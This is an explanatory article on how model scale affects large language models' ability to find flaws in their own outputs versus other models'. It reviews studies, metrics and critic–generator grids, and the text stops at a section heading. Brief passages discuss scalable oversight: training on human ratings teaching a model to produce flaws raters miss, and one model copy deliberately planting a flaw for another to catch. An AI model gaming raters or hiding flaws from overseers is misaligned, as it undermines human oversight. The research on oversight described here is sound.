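# How model scale affects finding flaws in one's own outputs versus other models' outputs

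## What is self-critique, and how is it compared with critique of others?

In self-critique, a large language model checks an answer that it wrote itself. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. These models make mistakes, and people rarely have time to check every answer, so developers have models do some of the checking. A program can generate many answers to one question and keep only those the model judges correct, and a developer can then train the model on them. Someone relying on a long summary can also ask the model to list its faults before deciding whether to trust it.

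Self-critique works better if the model is good at finding faults, and larger models generally are. But larger models also write better answers, so their remaining faults tend to be harder to find, and the misunderstanding that caused a fault may persist when the model checks its answer. Whether greater size helps a model find its own mistakes as much as those of other authors is an empirical question, and the difference is hard to measure.

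### Generators, critics and verdicts

The model that writes the answer is the generator (some papers say solver or policy), and the model that checks it is the critic (also verifier or judge). Checking is self-critique when one model plays both roles, and cross-critique when the answer comes from another model or a human. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally for a critic that receives a question x and a solution s. In self-critique, s is a sample from the critic's own distribution of answers to x, while in cross-critique it is a sample from some other distribution, which may mix the answers of several models. The definition doesn't require the critic to know whose answer it is checking.

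Strictly speaking, a critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an answer. Verification requires only a verdict of correct or incorrect, with or without a written explanation. Most studies after 2022 score only the verdict, because a computer can compare a verdict with an answer key but cannot easily grade an explanation. Tang and colleagues had people grade critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that scores a critique by its verdict. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but in 26.0% of all cases, or roughly a third of those with a right verdict, the verdict was right and the graders considered the critique poor. Studies that score verdicts therefore measure how well a model can tell that something is wrong, and readers should expect it to be somewhat worse at identifying what is wrong.

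### Three meanings of "larger"

The simplest measure of model scale is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare 37 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It uses loss because its five models were trained on different data, which made parameter counts a poor basis for comparison.

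Parameter counts are mostly useful for comparing models within a family, meaning models of different sizes from the same developer and generation, with similar training. Comparing them across families can be badly misleading. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 29 models grade the individual steps of olympiad-level proofs. Scores were out of 100, and a model could score high only by grading both correct and incorrect steps well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 70.9, while Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, with more than three times the parameters, scored 18.4.

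Compute and loss have a different weakness, which is that they can miss training done after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model only learns to predict text. A base model has had only pre-training, while a post-trained model has been trained further to follow instructions or to reason. Pre-training used to make up 90–99% of total training compute, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, but developers now rely heavily on later stages and on other methods that the usual accounting often misses. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Two models with equal pre-training loss may therefore differ considerably as critics.

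### Should a model be able to find its own mistakes?

One argument against expecting a model to find flaws in its own output is that if it understood a flaw well enough to point it out, it could perhaps have avoided it. Saunders and colleagues raise this argument before testing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used it to challenge then-popular self-correction methods, asking why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer straight away.

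Their experiments asked models to review and redo their own answers to grade-school mathematics problems, with no hint about which answers were right. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. In a version that stopped as soon as an answer was correct, accuracy rose to 84.3% and 97.5%. Some of that rise comes from having a second try, but the contrast suggests that the models could often produce a better answer and could not tell which answers needed one. Both models are old, and the experiment doesn't separate finding errors from fixing them, so it supports the pessimistic argument but doesn't settle it.

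The opposing argument is that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to problems in computational complexity theory where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but may take far longer to find one. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a filled grid is trivial. Wei notes that the advantage varies by task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

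Song and colleagues found this variation in models. They had base models from the Qwen-2 family answer trivia questions and then filter their own answers. The models, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, got between 14% and 41% right, and filtering changed those figures by less than one percentage point. This is expected, because a model that lacks a fact when it answers still lacks it when it checks. Checking a four-by-four Sudoku puzzle should be very easy, yet the Qwen-2 models up to 7 billion parameters could not do it well enough to gain essentially anything from filtering, while the 72-billion model went from 8.8% correct to about 26%.

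The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because models make different kinds of mistakes. A model generates answers with some randomness, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Checking the answer again has a fair chance of exposing such a mistake. But if the model has a false belief or misreads the question the same way every time, it will repeat the error when it checks. How much self-critique can achieve depends on the mix of these two kinds of mistakes, which may change as models grow.

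### The race that scale sets up

Saunders and colleagues describe "two competing trends" as models grow: models get better at checking answers in absolute terms, but their own flawed answers may become subtler. Song and colleagues give the extreme case of a generator that is already 99% accurate. Its few wrong answers are likely to be very subtle, and removing any of them may take a very strong critic.

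There is good evidence that errors get harder to detect as the generator gets stronger. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) held the critic fixed and varied the generator. On mathematics, the critic, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' wrong solutions often contained contradictions or other mistakes visible on the surface. Strong models would miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong conclusion, so a critic that follows the argument line by line finds little to object to.

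In self-critique the generator and the critic grow together. Nothing in the arguments above fixes which of them grows faster.

### The grid of critics and generators

In the basic experiment comparing self-critique with critique of others, each model in a set answers the same questions and then checks every model's answers, including its own. The results form a square grid with a row for each critic and a column for each generator. Each cell holds a measure of how well that critic did on that generator's answers, so the diagonal shows the results for self-critique.

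Comparing critics on the same generator's answers, down a column, shows what a better critic adds, while comparing generators under the same critic, along a row, shows how much harder the answers of better generators are to check. In grids for the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, Song and colleagues found that the benefit of checking rose with the critic's training compute and fell with the generator's. Moving along the diagonal, from a small model that checks itself to a large model that checks itself, changes critic and generator at once, so a study of self-critique alone cannot show what caused a change.

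Zhou and colleagues' grid has 15 models on each side. Lu and colleagues cut their results into three groups: a model checking itself, a model checking others in its own family, and a model checking other families. The middle group is useful because models from one family probably share many of their habits without being the same model. (Lu and colleagues count the base and post-trained versions of a model as two separate families.)

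The self-critique deficit is the amount by which a critic catches fewer errors in its own answers than in others' answers. Comparing one critic's catch rates on its own and others' answers can mislead, because some models' errors may be harder for other critics to catch too. In a small study by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote olympiad proofs, mathematicians marked 1,860 steps across 200 of these, and the three models then graded the same steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own proofs than in either other model's. This looks like a self-critique deficit, and Pandit and colleagues connect it with earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's proofs. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, caught a larger share of the errors in proofs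 by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in the others' proofs.

Much of the variation in a critic's scores therefore reflects which model's errors it is checking. Gemini's wrong steps were generally hard for strong critics to find, while Claude's were easy for all three critics. With only three models, there is little data left to estimate the separate effect of a model checking its own work. A larger grid helps because it shows how hard each generator's errors are for other models to find.

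Every wrong answer in such a grid is an on-policy error, meaning that the generator itself produced it. Some studies instead plant errors in correct solutions, which lets the experimenter control what the error is and where it appears. However, Pandit and colleagues warn that planted errors may not resemble those that models make naturally. A planted error also cannot reflect the generator's own misunderstanding.

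### What to put in the cells

The most direct measure is the false acceptance rate, usually called the false positive rate in papers, which is the share of wrong answers that the critic marks as correct. The critic catches the remaining errors, so the self-critique deficit is its false acceptance rate on its own answers minus its rate on other authors' answers.

Someone who wants to use a critic also cares about the correct answers it throws away. Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain for this purpose: the accuracy of the answers that the critic accepts, minus the generator's accuracy without any checking. Write p for the generator's accuracy, a for the share of correct answers that the critic accepts, and f for the false acceptance rate. Then

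verifier gain = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f) − p

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are correct. A little algebra turns the whole expression into

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(a − f) / (pa + (1 − p)f)

which shows two things at a glance. The gain is positive only if the critic accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. And because of the factor 1 − p, it shrinks towards zero as the generator approaches perfection, whatever the critic does. In practice the number stands for a procedure in which a program keeps drawing answers until the critic accepts one, with no limit on the number of draws. Lu and colleagues tried the procedure on 144 pairs of models with a limit of ten draws, and the formula predicted the actual improvement well, better than it did with a limit of three.

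Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap is more general. Let J be the average quality of a generator's answers. Use the critic's scores to filter those answers, or to give some of them more weight than others, and compute the average quality again. The absolute gap is

gap = J(after reweighting) − J(before)

If answers are simply right or wrong and the critic simply accepts or rejects, this is nearly the same thing as verifier gain, except that the gap reweights the answers to each question separately while verifier gain pools all the answers. Since a generator with 99% accuracy can gain one point at most, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room that was left for improvement:

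relative gap = average over questions of (quality after − quality before) / (best possible quality − quality before)

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Two models check their own answers, and for simplicity, each model's chance of success is the same on every question.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correct without checking | 50% | 90% |
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 98% |
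| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptance rate) | 40% | 70% |
| Own errors caught | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 70% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 66.7% | 92.6% |
| Verifier gain (absolute gap) | 16.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Relative gap | 33% | 26% |

If the large model gives 1,000 answers, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. It accepts 882 of the correct answers and rejects 30 of the wrong ones, so 91.2% of its verdicts are right. Of the 952 answers it accepts, 92.6% are correct, which is 2.6 points better than with no checking. If the small model gives 1,000 answers, it accepts 400 correct ones and 200 wrong ones, and rejects 100 correct ones and 300 wrong ones. Only 70% of its verdicts are right, but two thirds of the answers it accepts are correct, which is 16.7 points better than with no checking.

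The large model catches half as large a share of its own errors as the small model, even though its verdicts on its own answers are much more accurate. Its accuracy is higher because nine in ten of its answers are correct and it readily accepts answers. A critic that accepted everything would score 90% here without finding a single error. Another of Pandit and colleagues' results has the same problem. Their three models graded a larger share of the steps in their own proofs correctly than they had got right when writing them, which Pandit and colleagues take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a critic that accepted every step would match the author's score without checking anything, because it would be right on exactly the steps that are right. A higher score shows only that the critic rejects more wrong steps than right ones.

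The gain can also mislead, because in the example it would have fallen even if the large model had been no worse at catching errors. Suppose the large model had accepted 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, as the small model did. Its verdicts would be 78% accurate instead of 91.2%, and its gain would be 4.7 points instead of 2.6. So about 12 of the 14 points between the two models' gains come from the large model having fewer errors to remove, and only about two come from the change in how it checks.

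Dividing by the room for improvement doesn't fully solve the problem either. With those same acceptance rates, the relative gap would rise from 33% to 47% only because the generator got better. When more of the answers are correct, wrong answers make up a smaller share of what the critic accepts. A relative gap that grows with scale is therefore useful to someone who wants better answers, but it is weak evidence that the model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Judging that requires both the false acceptance rate and the share of correct answers accepted.

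### Why a model's own errors are not a fair sample

Comparing a critic's own column with the others is unfair even when every cell uses the right measure, because a model's own errors are all on questions it got wrong. Some of another model's errors are on questions the critic can answer correctly, and it can often catch those by working out the answer and seeing that it differs.

Another invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a critic catches 90% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and 30% of wrong answers to questions it cannot, no matter who wrote them. On a test of 100 questions, it solves 90. Its own errors are all on the ten it cannot solve, so it catches 30% of them. Another model gets 50 questions wrong, including those ten. The critic catches 90% of the errors on the other 40 questions and 30% on the shared ten, which makes 39 out of 50, or 78%. The critic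 therefore has a self-critique deficit of 48 points, even though authorship has no effect on which errors it catches.

Suppose the critic is instead a smaller model that behaves in the same way but solves only 50 of the 100 questions, including half of those that the other model got wrong. It also catches 30% of its own errors, but it catches 60% of the other model's, a deficit of 30 points. Growth from 50 to 90 questions solved therefore widens the deficit by 18 points, again without any self-bias. A researcher might expect the same widening if larger models had more self-bias, so this selection problem matters for any claim about scale.

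A fair comparison needs errors by other authors that are as hard to catch as the model's own. Zhou and colleagues partly achieve this by measuring error detection only on questions that every generator got wrong at least once, so that the questions are the same in every column. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of a judge's own wrong answers with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Both methods remove the advantage that a critic gets from easy questions, but they don't guarantee that the errors are equally subtle. On the same question, a weak model may contradict itself in the second line while a strong model gives a coherent argument that overlooks a case. The column averages in a large grid offer some check on this, since they show how often critics that wrote neither answer catch each kind of error.

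## What did the first scaling experiment find?

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues published the first experiment on how model scale affects self-critique. On their main task, larger models wrote better critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise.

The experiment was part of OpenAI's work on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge unaided. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and if raters keep missing a kind of flaw, training can teach the model to produce it. Model-written critiques could help raters notice such flaws. But the answers that most need checking usually come from the best model available, so the critic has to find flaws in answers as good as its own.

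### One model for answering and criticising

The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which a model summarises what a passage says about one topic. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. In one example, a story's narrator describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and finally thanks him as "Minecraft Steve". An answer to a question about the setting described it as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

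Contractors (labellers) wrote summaries and critiques, and the team fine-tuned models to imitate their work (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset). Each model learned five tasks together: writing a summary, saying whether a summary has a flaw, writing a critique, judging whether a critique is helpful, and revising a summary. For summarisation, the training data included about 6,000 summaries, 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of critiques.

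Saunders and colleagues trained the same network as both generator and critic, so they expected the critic to "know" about any mistake that the generator "knew" about. If they had trained the two separately, a poor self-critique might only have shown that the generator had learned something the critic had not.

They ranked their five models by loss on the human-written examples and gave no parameter counts, so the models' sizes are hard to compare with those in later studies.

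### Self-critique improved with scale

Labellers found something to criticise in the best models' summaries about 20% less often than in the smallest models'. They found no flaws in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest models'.

Each model then criticised its own summaries, and labellers judged whether each critique was helpful, meaning that it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. The share of helpful critiques rose with scale, even though better models had fewer flawed summaries to criticise. A critique of a flawless summary cannot be helpful, so the highest possible share was over 85% for the weakest models and under 70% for the best. The share also rose with scale when the team counted only summaries in which labellers had found a flaw themselves.

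The experiment measured how well a model can say what is wrong with a summary when it has to assume that something is, so these figures are not catch rates in the sense of the previous section. The team made the model critique every summary by starting its reply with a "yes" to the question of whether there was anything to criticise. The model could not accept a summary, so there is no false acceptance rate. Studies that score only verdicts, such as *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023), instead measure whether a model can tell that something is wrong.

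The bar for a helpful critique was also fairly low, since pointing out a minor error could be enough. In one randomly drawn sample, the largest model had summarised an article about Mike Pompeo and written "principals" where it meant "principles". All five of its distinct critiques of its own summary were about that word, and labellers marked three of them as helpful.

A bigger problem is the lack of ground truth, which Saunders and colleagues list first among their limitations. Labellers decided which summaries were flawed and which critiques were right. They sometimes trusted a summary too much, and a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a good critique of a poor one. When comparing critiques, labellers agreed only about 75% of the time.

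This could make the trend look better than it was. If labellers overlook a subtle flaw, the summary drops out of the set of flawed summaries, leaving only flaws that people can see. Large models probably make more of these subtle flaws, so the filter may have removed many of the cases where self-critique was most likely to fail.

The training data may have favoured large models too. Most of the critiques in it were of summaries by relatively capable models, which were much like a large model's own summaries but better than a small model's. Saunders and colleagues mention this but believe the effect was minimal.

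### Reading the grid

The team also had the models criticise each other's summaries, which gives a grid of critics and generators like the one described earlier. Each cell shows the share of critiques that labellers found helpful, counting only summaries in which labellers had found a flaw.

Larger critics did better on summaries from any given generator, but a given critic's critiques were helpful less often as the generator got larger. When models critiqued their own summaries, the share of helpful critiques rose with scale, so the critic's gain in skill outweighed the greater difficulty of critiquing its own summaries.

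A rising diagonal doesn't mean that large models criticise themselves as well as they criticise others. Invented figures for two models show why:

| | Small model's summaries | Large model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Small model as critic | 40% | 30% |
| Large model as critic | 70% | 60% |

The small model scores 40% when critiquing its own summaries and 30% on the large model's, while the large model scores 60% on its own and 70% on the small model's. Self-critique therefore improves with scale, but the raw self-critique deficit (the score on the other model's summaries minus the score on one's own) goes from minus 10 to plus 10 points. Neither model has any special difficulty with its own work, since the large model's summaries are 10 points harder for both critics.

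The trends that Saunders and colleagues report would produce the same pattern, so a simple comparison of "self" with "others" would show a deficit appearing with scale. If the generator and critic shared a misunderstanding, the diagonal cell would instead be lower than the rest of its row and column would predict. Saunders and colleagues used the grid to compare the two trends and did not report a test for this. Their result is therefore good evidence that self-critique improved with scale on this task, but little evidence about whether it kept pace with critique of equally difficult work by others.

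### Tasks with a known right answer

The team repeated the self-critique experiment on four artificial tasks where a program could check both the answer and the critique:

| Task | Answer | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | True or false values that satisfy a logical formula | A clause that the values do not satisfy |
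| Alphabetising | A list of 18 words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order |
| Reading comprehension | Answers to two multiple-choice questions about a passage | The question with a wrong answer, and the right answer |

These tasks remove two of the doubts about the summaries. Labeller error plays no part, and each model learned to criticise from answers that a model of its own size had produced, so large models had no advantage from the choice of training examples. (This has a cost, which is that models of different sizes no longer trained on the same data.)

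When models critiqued their own wrong answers, the share of correct critiques generally rose with scale, but not consistently across the four tasks. Saunders and colleagues concluded that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend".

The difference between tasks fits Wei's point that checking saves more work on some tasks than on others. A 3-SAT critic can check the clauses one at a time, while a critic that corrects a reading comprehension answer has to answer the question itself.

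### Revising an answer with one's own critique

If a model can say what is wrong with its summary, it may be able to fix it. To test this, the team had each model write a summary, criticise it and revise it using the critique. For comparison, the model also revised the summary without a critique. The team measured the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the revision beat the original, so 50% means no improvement. A model could also keep its original summary if it scored the original as less flawed than the revision.

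Larger models improved their summaries both with and without a critique, while small models hardly improved them at all. When the team took away the option of keeping the original, small models did exceptionally badly at revising with a critique. Even for large models, revision with a critique seemed to beat direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful.

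Writing and ranking eight critiques takes extra computation. Using that computation to write eight summaries from scratch and keep the one the model scored as least likely to be flawed worked about as well. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best possibly worked better. The benefit of critiques may therefore have come largely from having more attempts to choose from. In the Alignment Forum post *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team thought that a win rate of around 60% was suggestive but too small to be decisive evidence that the critiques were good.

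The same model wrote, criticised and revised in this experiment, so the results cannot show which of the three jobs was too hard for small models. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) varied the size of the model in each role separately, on five benchmarks and with two model families. The size of the critic mattered least. Even a critic with 0.6 billion parameters gave better results than revision with no critique. When a 32-billion-parameter critic wrote a correct critique, the small critic's version was usually at least not misleading, although it missed some errors. These models are much newer, but the result suggests that the failure of small models to improve their summaries in 2022 is weak evidence that they were bad critics, because they may have been unable to use a good critique.

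### Knowing that an answer is flawed and saying why

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know how large the gap between these two abilities was and whether it shrank as models grew.

They needed to put three abilities on one scale: generating answers, discriminating between good and poor ones, and critiquing. They did so by using each ability to choose an answer and then measuring how good the chosen answers were:

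- **Generating (G).** The model writes one answer, and nobody selects anything.
- **Discriminating (D).** The model writes two answers to the same question, scores how likely each is to have a flaw, and keeps the one with the lower score.
- **Critiquing (C).** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and keeps the answer with the less severe criticism.

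Each gap is the difference between two of these results. If the answers were right 50% of the time under G, 60% under D and 56% under C, the gap between generating and discriminating would be 10 points, the gap between generating and critiquing would be 6, and the gap between critiquing and discriminating (the CD gap) would be 4. The first gap is an early form of the generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues later defined.

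A model can get many verdicts right just by recognising which questions are hard, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. Testing models on this choice also allows a fairer comparison between those whose answers have different error rates.

For summaries, one measure of quality was the win rate against the model's ordinary answers, which can't reach 100%. Given two answers, a perfect judge keeps the first one in half of cases, which counts as a tie with itself. In the other half, it keeps the second, better answer, which counts as a win. The maximum win rate is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75%, or 1 − 1/(2N) with N answers.

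Discriminating (telling that an output is flawed) and critiquing (saying why) both beat plain generation, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, both advantages may have grown slightly with scale. Larger models were better at both discriminating and critiquing summaries, but discriminating stayed ahead by about the same margin from the smallest model to the largest.

On the artificial tasks, the CD gap was positive for 3-SAT but negative for addition and reading comprehension, where critiques did better than the discriminator. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative gaps come from how they measured critiquing. A program checked every critique, so a model could propose a flaw without being confident that it was real. The discriminator had no such help. The CD gap may have shrunk with scale on most of these tasks, but the trend was the opposite on reading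 comprehension.

The team then tried to get better results from critiques on summaries. Picking the best of eight critiques by the model's own helpfulness score worked better than using a single one. Showing a person all eight worked better still, but even that seemed to fall short of the discriminator. Using critiques to choose among four answers worked better than choosing between two, but choosing among eight was possibly worse than choosing among four. Larger models did not seem to benefit more than small ones from having more answers.

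Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, explained to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, why this gap matters for safety. If a model can detect many problems that it leaves out of its critiques, people who rely on the critiques will miss them. If the gap is small, one copy of a model would probably report a flaw that another copy had deliberately planted. Leike's argument assumes that training a discriminator draws out all the information the model has about flaws. He thinks this is reasonable because fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the network, so it can use information stored anywhere in it.

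This reading calls for some caution. Filan objected that a discriminator trained on human labels might learn what looks like a problem to people rather than what is one. A discriminator can also be right for reasons that would not make a critique. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's summaries tend to have flaws. It could then predict that a summary is flawed without identifying the flaw. The CD gap therefore probably reflects both flaws the model could have described and judgements that were not based on any specific flaw.

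Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look more directly for flaws that a model notices but doesn't report. *MMPCBench* (2026) gave five multimodal models flawed inputs and found that 46% of the flaws noted in the reasoning were missing from the final response. In *RPCBench* (2026), which used requests for recommendations with faulty premises, the figure was 27% across seven models. The flaws were in the user's input, so neither result is about self-critique. The results also point to a different failure from the one in 2022, since a model whose reasoning mentions a flaw can clearly put it into words.

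### Helping people find flaws

Saunders and colleagues were interested in self-critique mainly as a way to help human raters, and they tested this with their best model. Labellers read a summary and wrote as many critiques of it as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. The summaries were written by the same model, by labellers doing their best, or by labellers who deliberately included a hard-to-detect flaw.

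Labellers with assistance found about 50% more flaws, with increases in all three kinds of summary. Labellers working alone criticised 54% of the model's own summaries, while those with assistance criticised 78%. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labellers also found more major and critical ones. In an earlier trial, four critiques raised the average number of flaws found per summary from 0.74 to 1.06, and eight raised it to 1.31, so part of the benefit came from showing people a longer list.

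People who see eight suggestions may also accept some bad ones. Results from the deliberately misleading summaries suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because the writers of those summaries had recorded the flaw they intended. Labellers found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with assistance. The writers also judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labellers to be valid, close to the 73% for labellers working alone.

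Although the same model criticised its own summaries and those written by people, the experiment can't show whether it was worse at finding flaws in its own. Only the misleading summaries had a known flaw, and a person had planted it. When an audience member asked how subtle the planted flaws were, Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, acknowledged that people may introduce flaws that are not difficult to find. The experiment also can't show how scale affects criticism, because it used only one critic.

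One randomly chosen case illustrates the difference between planted and natural errors. The question was what happened to a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990, when soldiers took her father away. The misleading summary said that they came for her mother. The model's critique corrected this precisely, and a labeller working alone spotted it too. The model's own summary said that Yafa was afraid the soldiers would take her candy. The critique that the labeller adopted said only that this answer was incorrect, so the labeller had to add what had really happened. The planted error was a single wrong word in an otherwise accurate sentence, while the model's own summary missed the point of the story.

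### What reinforcement learning might change

All of these models learned by imitating people. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether self-critique would still improve with scale if developers trained both the generator and the critic with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. It might not, because if the reward comes from people who overlook certain flaws, a stronger generator may become better at producing those flaws.

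OpenAI returned to part of this question two years later in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The team trained critics with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then judged whether critiques pointed them out. The critics were models from the GPT-4 family, with pre-training compute ranging from about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's to the full amount. Larger critics missed fewer bugs. Training for criticism also helped, and the team estimated that ChatGPT would need around 30 times as much pre-training compute to get the same improvement from size alone.

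Models catch more bugs partly by making more claims. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. On flaws that people had found in ChatGPT's unaltered code, the critic trained with reinforcement learning could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, though its claims were more often correct. The team attributes the lower thoroughness partly to the critic's caution and partly to its having less training than ChatGPT. Results on planted bugs may therefore not apply to errors that models make on their own.

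This experiment covers one column of the grid, because critics of every size checked code from the same source. It shows that critics can keep improving with scale under reinforcement learning when the answers stay equally hard. *Critique-RL* (2025) also keeps the generator fixed while improving the critic with reinforcement learning. Neither experiment covers the diagonal, where the generator grows and improves along with the critic, which is the case Saunders and colleagues were unsure about.

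## Do larger models judge their own answers better?

OpenAI trained the models in its experiments to write critiques. Most people who ask a model to check its work just prompt one that has no special training as a critic. Among models prompted this way, larger ones were also better at judging their own answers to mathematics problems. Size made no difference on some other tasks, and even in mathematics the improvement looks large or small depending on the measure.

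The main studies of this question tested models from 2023 and 2024, such as PaLM-2, Llama-2, Qwen-2 and GPT-4. Their scores are out of date, and so is any claim about how large a model must be to check an answer. The differences between tasks and the ways the measurements can mislead are more likely to apply to current models.

### Five sizes of PaLM-2

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, by Liangchen Luo and colleagues at Google, compared base models of five sizes from PaLM-2, a family that Google released in 2023. Google did not publish the parameter counts, so the paper labels the models by relative size, from XXS to L. The models answered questions from three tests: GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems; HumanEval, 164 short Python programming tasks; and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each model gave 64 answers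 to every GSM8K and TruthfulQA question and 100 to every HumanEval task, for a total of about 780,000 answers.

The team then selected 3,234 of these answers as a benchmark, half of them right and half wrong. Each critic's prompt included a few example critiques. The critic wrote an analysis of each answer, then judged whether it was right. Because of the even split, a critic that accepts every answer scores 50%, the same as guessing, so a high score here requires telling right answers from wrong ones.

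On mathematics and TruthfulQA, all PaLM-2, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models of medium size or smaller scored close to 50% at judging their own answers, and only the largest PaLM-2 was clearly better. On code, even that model scored only 54%. Luo and colleagues took this as evidence that critique is an "emergent" ability, one that appears only above a certain size. If there was such a threshold, it applied only to that generation of models, since the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model mentioned earlier can grade steps of olympiad proofs, which are far harder than these problems.

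The team also made a grid for each of the three tasks, with all five sizes as critics and as generators. The diagonals, which show self-critique, differed by task:

- **Mathematics (GSM8K).** Larger models judged their own answers more accurately.
- **TruthfulQA.** Models of every size were close to guessing.
- **Code (HumanEval).** Models of every size did poorly.

Large models were generally good at judging small models' answers. Luo and colleagues expected this because small models tend to make more obvious errors.

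The code result is probably weak evidence about self-critique in particular, because the critics could not run the programs they were judging. Luo and colleagues note that even expert programmers often find it hard to judge code without running it.

### How the choice of answers lowered the scores

Luo and colleagues concluded that self-critique is especially difficult. Part of the difficulty came from their two-step method for choosing the answers.

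First, they looked for convincing wrong answers. For each question and generator, they found the model's most common wrong answer and picked a response that reached it, favouring longer responses. For code, they picked a program that passed as many of the automatic tests as possible while failing at least one.

Second, they kept only questions on which the model was undecided. They divided the number of times that it gave the correct answer by the number of times that it gave its most common wrong answer, and kept questions where this ratio was near one. For mathematics the range was roughly 0.35 to 1.4. (For code they only removed the easier questions, because there were so few to begin with.)

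Both steps make sense for a benchmark that is meant to separate strong critics from weak ones, but they are hard on a model that checks itself. Take a question to which a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 20%. Suppose that it checks an answer by solving the problem again and seeing whether the results match. It will accept the correct answer 40% of the time and reject the common wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average score is 50%, exactly what it would get by guessing. More generally, if the model reaches the correct answer with probability c and the common wrong answer with probability w, this kind of checking scores

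accuracy = 50% + (c − w) / 2

and the second step picks questions where c and w are close.

Without the selection, the same model's score on that question would rise to about 57%, because a wrong answer picked at random would be one of the less common ones a third of the time, and the model would rarely reach those again. On an easier question, where it is right 80% of the time and gives the common wrong answer 10% of the time, it would score 85%. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out the second step, with critics more accurate on questions where the model's own answers mostly agreed.

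The penalty mainly affects self-critique, assuming the team used each model's own answers to choose its questions, as their definition of the ratio suggests. A large model that checks a small model's answers sees questions on which the small model's answers were mixed. The large model may find those questions easy, in which case c is well above w. The selection therefore lowers the diagonal more than the cells for large critics and small generators, and the grid exaggerates how much worse large models are at judging their own work.

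The difference between the two tasks seems real, although the selection alone could also explain the TruthfulQA result, since a model that only solved the question again would score about 50% at any size. The team chose the mathematics answers in much the same way, yet larger models did score better on those, probably because they did more than solve the problem again, such as noticing a faulty step. Luo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers on TruthfulQA mostly come from false beliefs, which the model still has when it checks. Song and colleagues' trivia experiment supports this, because it involved no such selection and models of every size still gained almost nothing from checking.

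### A filter before the vote

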